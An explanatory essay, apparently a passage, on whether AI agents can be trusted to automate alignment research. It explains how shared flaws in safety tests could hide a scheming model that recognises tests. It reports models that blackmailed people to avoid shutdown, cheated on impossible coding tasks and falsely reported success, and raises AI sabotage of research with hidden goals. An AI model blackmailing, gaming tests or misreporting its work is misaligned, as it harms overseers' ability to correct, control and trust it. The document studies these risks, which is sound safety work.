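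In direct work, an agent can often get good results from known techniques without understanding why they work, but it may fix the problems that tests reveal and leave their cause in place. This sort of fix had been applied to the models that passed the standard questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled their bad training data. Cotton-Barratt also imagines a more ambitious form of direct work, in which an AI system that already cares about being aligned reflects on each change to itself. This could use all of the system's intelligence, but people would need to be confident that its initial aims were good enough.

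Mistakes in conceptual research could do the most harm. Cotton-Barratt counts designing benchmarks and other measures as conceptual research, and says this is often the hardest part of what people now treat as empirical research. Every measure depends on an explanatory hypothesis. A high score on an honesty test is evidence of honesty only if the model gave its answers because it was honest, and not for some other reason, for example because it recognized the test. If that hypothesis is wrong, the mistake affects every experiment that uses the measure.

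Conceptual work is also the hardest to check. Carlsmith defines it as work that people can evaluate only by thinking and arguing about it, because no experiment or formal proof is available when they need to decide. Relativity would not count, however original it was, because physicists could test its predictions. Philosophers and forecasters of the distant future have no such tests or proofs to settle their disagreements, which tend to last.

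Cotton-Barratt and Carlsmith draw somewhat different lessons from this. Cotton-Barratt expects agents to automate much empirical research before they are good at conceptual research, which makes it more urgent to decide which metrics the agents should optimize. Carlsmith hopes that huge amounts of automated empirical research could help with conceptual research by testing ways to evaluate it. For instance, researchers could insert subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether an AI assistant helps people find them. This seems a good use of agents, but someone would still have to judge whether finding planted mistakes is good practice for finding real ones.

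### The argument for unseen errors

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute argue that automated alignment research could persuade careful people that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent sabotages the research. Sabotage is a separate risk, since an AI system with hidden goals might plant flaws in its work or hold back its best ideas. Bowkis and colleagues also set aside the possibility that nobody finds a way to align the next system, because people would then know they had failed.

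Their first premise is that the research has to deliver an overall safety assessment before a developer releases a new system. This is an estimate, from all the evidence, of how likely it is that the system is not secretly pursuing goals of its own. The assessment has to show a low risk and be calibrated, so that if a developer gave 99% to each of a hundred systems, about 99 of them would turn out to be safe. If the new system will do alignment research itself, the developer must also estimate whether people will be able to judge that research well enough to assess the next system.

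Next, they claim that nobody can produce such an assessment without doing hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as checking a mathematical proof, has clear criteria for success. A fuzzy task lacks them but may still be easy to supervise. For example, people can reliably tell whether a picture shows a bus, even though nobody can write down exactly how to decide. A fuzzy task is hard to supervise when human judgement about it is systematically flawed. A developer could cancel out random mistakes by asking more reviewers, but a bias that the reviewers share would remain.

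Bowkis and colleagues discuss two of these tasks at length. One is deciding what to measure. Developers can't put a possibly dangerous system in a position to do serious harm and watch what happens, so they have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests, experiments on deliberately misaligned models and readings of a network's internal activity. Somebody then has to judge how much they can infer about the system from each result. The other task is combining many pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues also mention directing the research as a whole, which includes noticing that a body of work is too narrow.

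They point to the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through, as evidence that scientists misjudge such things. The example is slightly unfair to the physicists, who knew of no other wave that travelled without a medium. Correcting the mistake took both a surprising result and a new hypothesis. Michelson and Morley's experiment failed to find the aether's expected effect in 1887, and Einstein published special relativity, which did not need an aether, 18 years later, in 1905.

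In TASTE, experienced safety researchers initially agreed on which proposal was better barely more often than chance. This shows that their judgement is noisy but doesn't show that they share a bias, so it supports only part of the premise.

If the premise is right, alignment research will contain systematic errors that reviewers miss, whether people or agents do the work. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the agents' errors will be harder to find, and that people may not get a second chance to correct them.

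### Ten tests with one flaw

The problem of combining evidence is easiest to see with numbers. These are invented for illustration.

Suppose a developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that a new model is scheming, meaning that it strategically pursues a hidden objective. The developer runs ten tests. A safe model always passes, and a scheming model passes each test a third of the time. The new model passes all ten.

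If the tests are independent, a scheming model would pass them all with a probability of (1/3)¹⁰, or 1 in 59,049. Since the initial odds were even, Bayes' rule gives the chance that the model is safe as

1 / (1 + 1/59,049) ≈ 99.998%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that all ten tests share a flaw that lets any model pass. For example, each test might contain a clue that it is a test, so a scheming model knows when to behave. The probability that a scheming model passes all ten is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/59,049, or just over 0.1. The chance that the model is safe drops to about 1/1.1, or 91%. With the same test results, the risk that the model is scheming has risen from 1 in 59,050 to about 1 in 11.

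Extra evidence helps only if it deals with the flaw:

| Tests passed | Chance that the model is safe |
|---|---|
| Ten independent tests | 99.998% |
| Ten tests with a 10% chance of a shared flaw | 91% |
| A hundred tests with the same 10% chance of a shared flaw | 91% |
| Ten tests with a 10% chance of a shared flaw, and one test that can't have it | 97% |
| Ten tests with a 1% chance of a shared flaw | 99% |

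Ninety more tests of the same sort remove almost none of the risk, while one test of a different sort removes about two thirds of it. Agents can produce a lot of evidence quickly, so a developer who relies on the number of results could easily become overconfident.

The 10% is also the hardest number to estimate. A shared flaw is a rival explanation of the test results, and an assessor who never thinks of it in effect gives it a probability of zero. Weak hypothesis formation would therefore produce unjustified confidence rather than an obvious failure. The UltraDiscovery experiment is a worrying precedent, because without hints even the strongest agents did not propose the one hidden cause behind its stalls.

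Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each give evidence that the next system is safe, but all assume that a model's behaviour comes from the persona it has adopted. Even if each paper is sound on its own terms, all ten could fail if that assumption is wrong. Researchers have already had to qualify the persona account because of experiments on emergent misalignment, so the assumption could plausibly be wrong.

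Papers can also share flaws because copies of one model wrote them, because their reviewers have the same biases, or because their methods are similar. Some of these links are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same interpretability technique. Others may appear suddenly, as when a new model learns to influence its own training and every paper that assumed models couldn't do so becomes unreliable at once.

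A developer might avoid the problem by basing the assessment on a handful of key papers, but if an agent picks them, the developer has to trust its judgement about which ones matter. Bowkis and colleagues suggest a more promising variation, in which an agent designs a few new studies to capture what a large body of research has found. A second agent sees only those studies and tries to predict the conclusions of the original research. BoxingGym scores explanations in much the same way. People would have far less to check, although a flaw that runs through the whole body of research would probably be in the new studies too.

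### Why AI errors may be harder to spot

Part of the reason is that training agents on human approval rewards research that looks right to reviewers, so the errors that remain will tend to be ones reviewers don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues cite tests with impossible programming tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of attempts and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Researchers could catch this behaviour because they knew that no honest solution existed, which they won't know about an open question in alignment.

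Agents may also make mistakes that no person would. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under test what the experiment is for. A reviewer could correct that in seconds, but might never think to look. Models can pick up much subtler clues, such as signs of who wrote a text, so a model could recognize a test from details that people can't see.

Copies of one model are likely to make the same mistakes, so they can't catch each other's as easily as different human groups can. Reviewers who have to get through a lot of research in a hurry will also miss more errors. An argument that a superintelligence is safe might use concepts that people can't follow, in which case they couldn't find an error at all. No tool can check a safety assessment the way Lean can check a mathematical proof that nobody can follow.

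These reasons do not all apply equally today. Wen and colleagues found that people can still follow most of what agents produce. But models are already trained on human approval, and copies of a model are already similar to each other, and these seem the stronger grounds for concern. Human research has some of the same faults, since scientists also write to please reviewers and follow the same fashions. The argument requires only that these faults be worse in automated research, but nobody has measured how large the difference is.

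### A second chance

Scientists often make systematic errors and usually find them later. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't rely on finding theirs in time, because a developer who trusts a mistaken assessment may release a dangerous system before anyone notices the error.

*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* (2026), a note by a member of the institute's alignment team, attributes the difficulty to a trade-off between safe and direct feedback. Testing a drug in a dish is safe but may not predict what it does in the body. Testing it on patients shows directly whether it works, but they may die if it fails. Capabilities researchers can get fairly direct feedback at little risk, since a bad idea eventually leads to a poor benchmark score or lost profit. Alignment researchers can't release a superintelligence and adjust its training after misalignment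 causes a catastrophe. So agents might speed up capabilities research much more than alignment research, even if alignment is solvable.

How serious this problem is depends largely on whether lessons from today's models will apply to much more capable ones. Some evidence is encouraging. Leike reports that several models from early 2025 would blackmail people to avoid being shut down, and that fairly simple additions to Anthropic's training brought such behaviour close to zero in its tests from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards. That error was found before it did serious harm, and other errors may be too if each generation of models differs only a little from the last.

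*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which an Anthropic researcher adapted in 2025 from an internal document, argues that the misaligned models developers had found by then were easy to recognise because they often stated their bad intentions in their written reasoning. A more capable model may hide its intentions better, so success with the obvious cases is weak evidence about the cases that matter most.

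### Letting people choose the measures

Leike accepts that automated alignment research is a hard fuzzy task, and says Anthropic made little progress on such tasks in 2025 despite working on them for much of the year. But Leike thinks agents can do a lot without mastering fuzzy tasks. In several areas, people have found ways to measure progress, such as PGR and automated audits, so agents can search for methods that improve those measures. In other areas, people could write a marking scheme, let agents optimise against it, and revise it whenever the agents find a loophole.

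This reply works well for finding methods, and both of Anthropic's agent studies support it. But it leaves the most important hypotheses to people, who have to decide what a number shows about a system more capable than any they have tested. People find that hard too. In October 2026, Anthropic retired the alignment goal in its public roadmap while it reconsidered which goals would be most effective. As part of that goal, the company had run an extra check on its training data, which found nothing that existing reviews had missed. That result alone can't show whether the data had no other problems or the check and the reviews shared the same blind spots.

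If people keep choosing every measure, they will limit the pace of research, so developers will be tempted to let agents choose. Bowkis and colleagues warn that a flaw in a measure designed by an agent would spread to all the work that uses it.

Leike also suggests making up for agents' poor taste by letting them try many things, filtering the findings and repeating the most interesting experiments many times. Repetition guards against luck, but an experiment with a flawed design will give the same misleading answer every time. In response to the problem of shared errors, Leike says that people will keep evaluating the important results for some time and can change the agents' instructions when they see a pattern of mistakes, though this doesn't help with mistakes people can't see.

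### Checking instead of proposing

Another reply is that people don't need agents with good judgement if they can recognise a good idea themselves. In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, Leike said evaluation is easier than generation for many tasks, including alignment research. In 2022, Leike had asked what the best of a million ideas from a future model would look like. The 2022 proposal also includes an answer to sceptics: if people can't tell whether an alignment proposal is good, they can't safely adopt one from a human researcher either.

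The claim is plainly true for proofs. An explanation is harder to check because the checker has to know the rival explanations, so people may need to generate several hypotheses of their own to evaluate one of the agent's.

Reviewers' errors also matter more when they choose from very many ideas. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 200 of a million ideas are good, and that reviewers accept all the good ones and one in a thousand of the bad ones. They will accept about 1,000 bad ideas, five for every good one, even though they judge 99.9% of the ideas correctly. If the agents have learned what reviewers like, the ratio of bad ideas to good ones will be higher.

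Carlsmith also points out that when people read a colleague's paper, they usually have reason to think the colleague was honestly trying to get things right. This evidence about how the work was produced makes up for some of what they can't check in the paper itself. They have much less of this evidence about an AI system's work. So people might be able to evaluate human alignment research well enough, but not research of the same quality from an AI system.

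### Extending human supervision

Developers could also use AI to help people check AI, an approach called scalable oversight. In one version, debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. If one defends a long safety argument, the other picks out the step it considers weakest, and they argue about that step until the disagreement comes down to something the judge can assess. The judge therefore doesn't have to evaluate the whole argument.

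The method suits arguments in which each step follows strictly from the last, so one bad step defeats the conclusion. Safety assessments are rarely like that. One step might be to decide how far results from a small, deliberately misaligned model apply to a much larger one, and experts could disagree about this however narrow the question. Even if the judge gets every step right, someone has to combine the answers, which are probabilities that may share a hidden flaw. Bowkis and colleagues say that existing scalable oversight methods have no good way to combine such answers. A debater could in principle point out a shared flaw, but only one it has thought of.

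Carlsmith doubts that a large team of people with no physics training could evaluate new work in string theory, no matter how they divided the task or how many debates they heard. Developers can at least measure where such limits lie. They could take recent string theory results that a model has not seen and test whether physicists from other fields can reach them with the model's help. These experiments have known answers, and automated researchers could run many of them.

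The remaining option is to train agents on research tasks that people can check and rely on the skill to carry over to tasks they can't. For instance, developers might train an agent to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and hope it learns enough about models to design a new experiment that reveals whether one is honest. Carlsmith suggests testing this transfer in steps. If people can check problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train the agent on the first level and test it on the second.

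Success at the second level is evidence, but the step to the third may differ in a way nobody has noticed. An agent trained to predict flawed honesty tests may just learn to predict the flaws. To know when a skill will carry over, researchers need an explanation of how models generalise, one of the things they hoped the agents would find.

Deliberately misaligned models offer a partial solution, because their builders know what is wrong with them. Developers could have agents write full safety assessments of many such models, mixed with safe ones, and count how often an assessment that reports a low risk is wrong. This would test how well the agents combine evidence, as well as each separate experiment. However, it would cover only the kinds of misalignment that people know how to create, and the audits of models with hidden behaviours have shown that some ways of creating it make it much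 easier to find.

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* supports automating alignment research. But it argues that people should keep working on the hardest parts themselves, because otherwise they won't know what they are building the automated researcher to do or be able to tell it how well it is doing.
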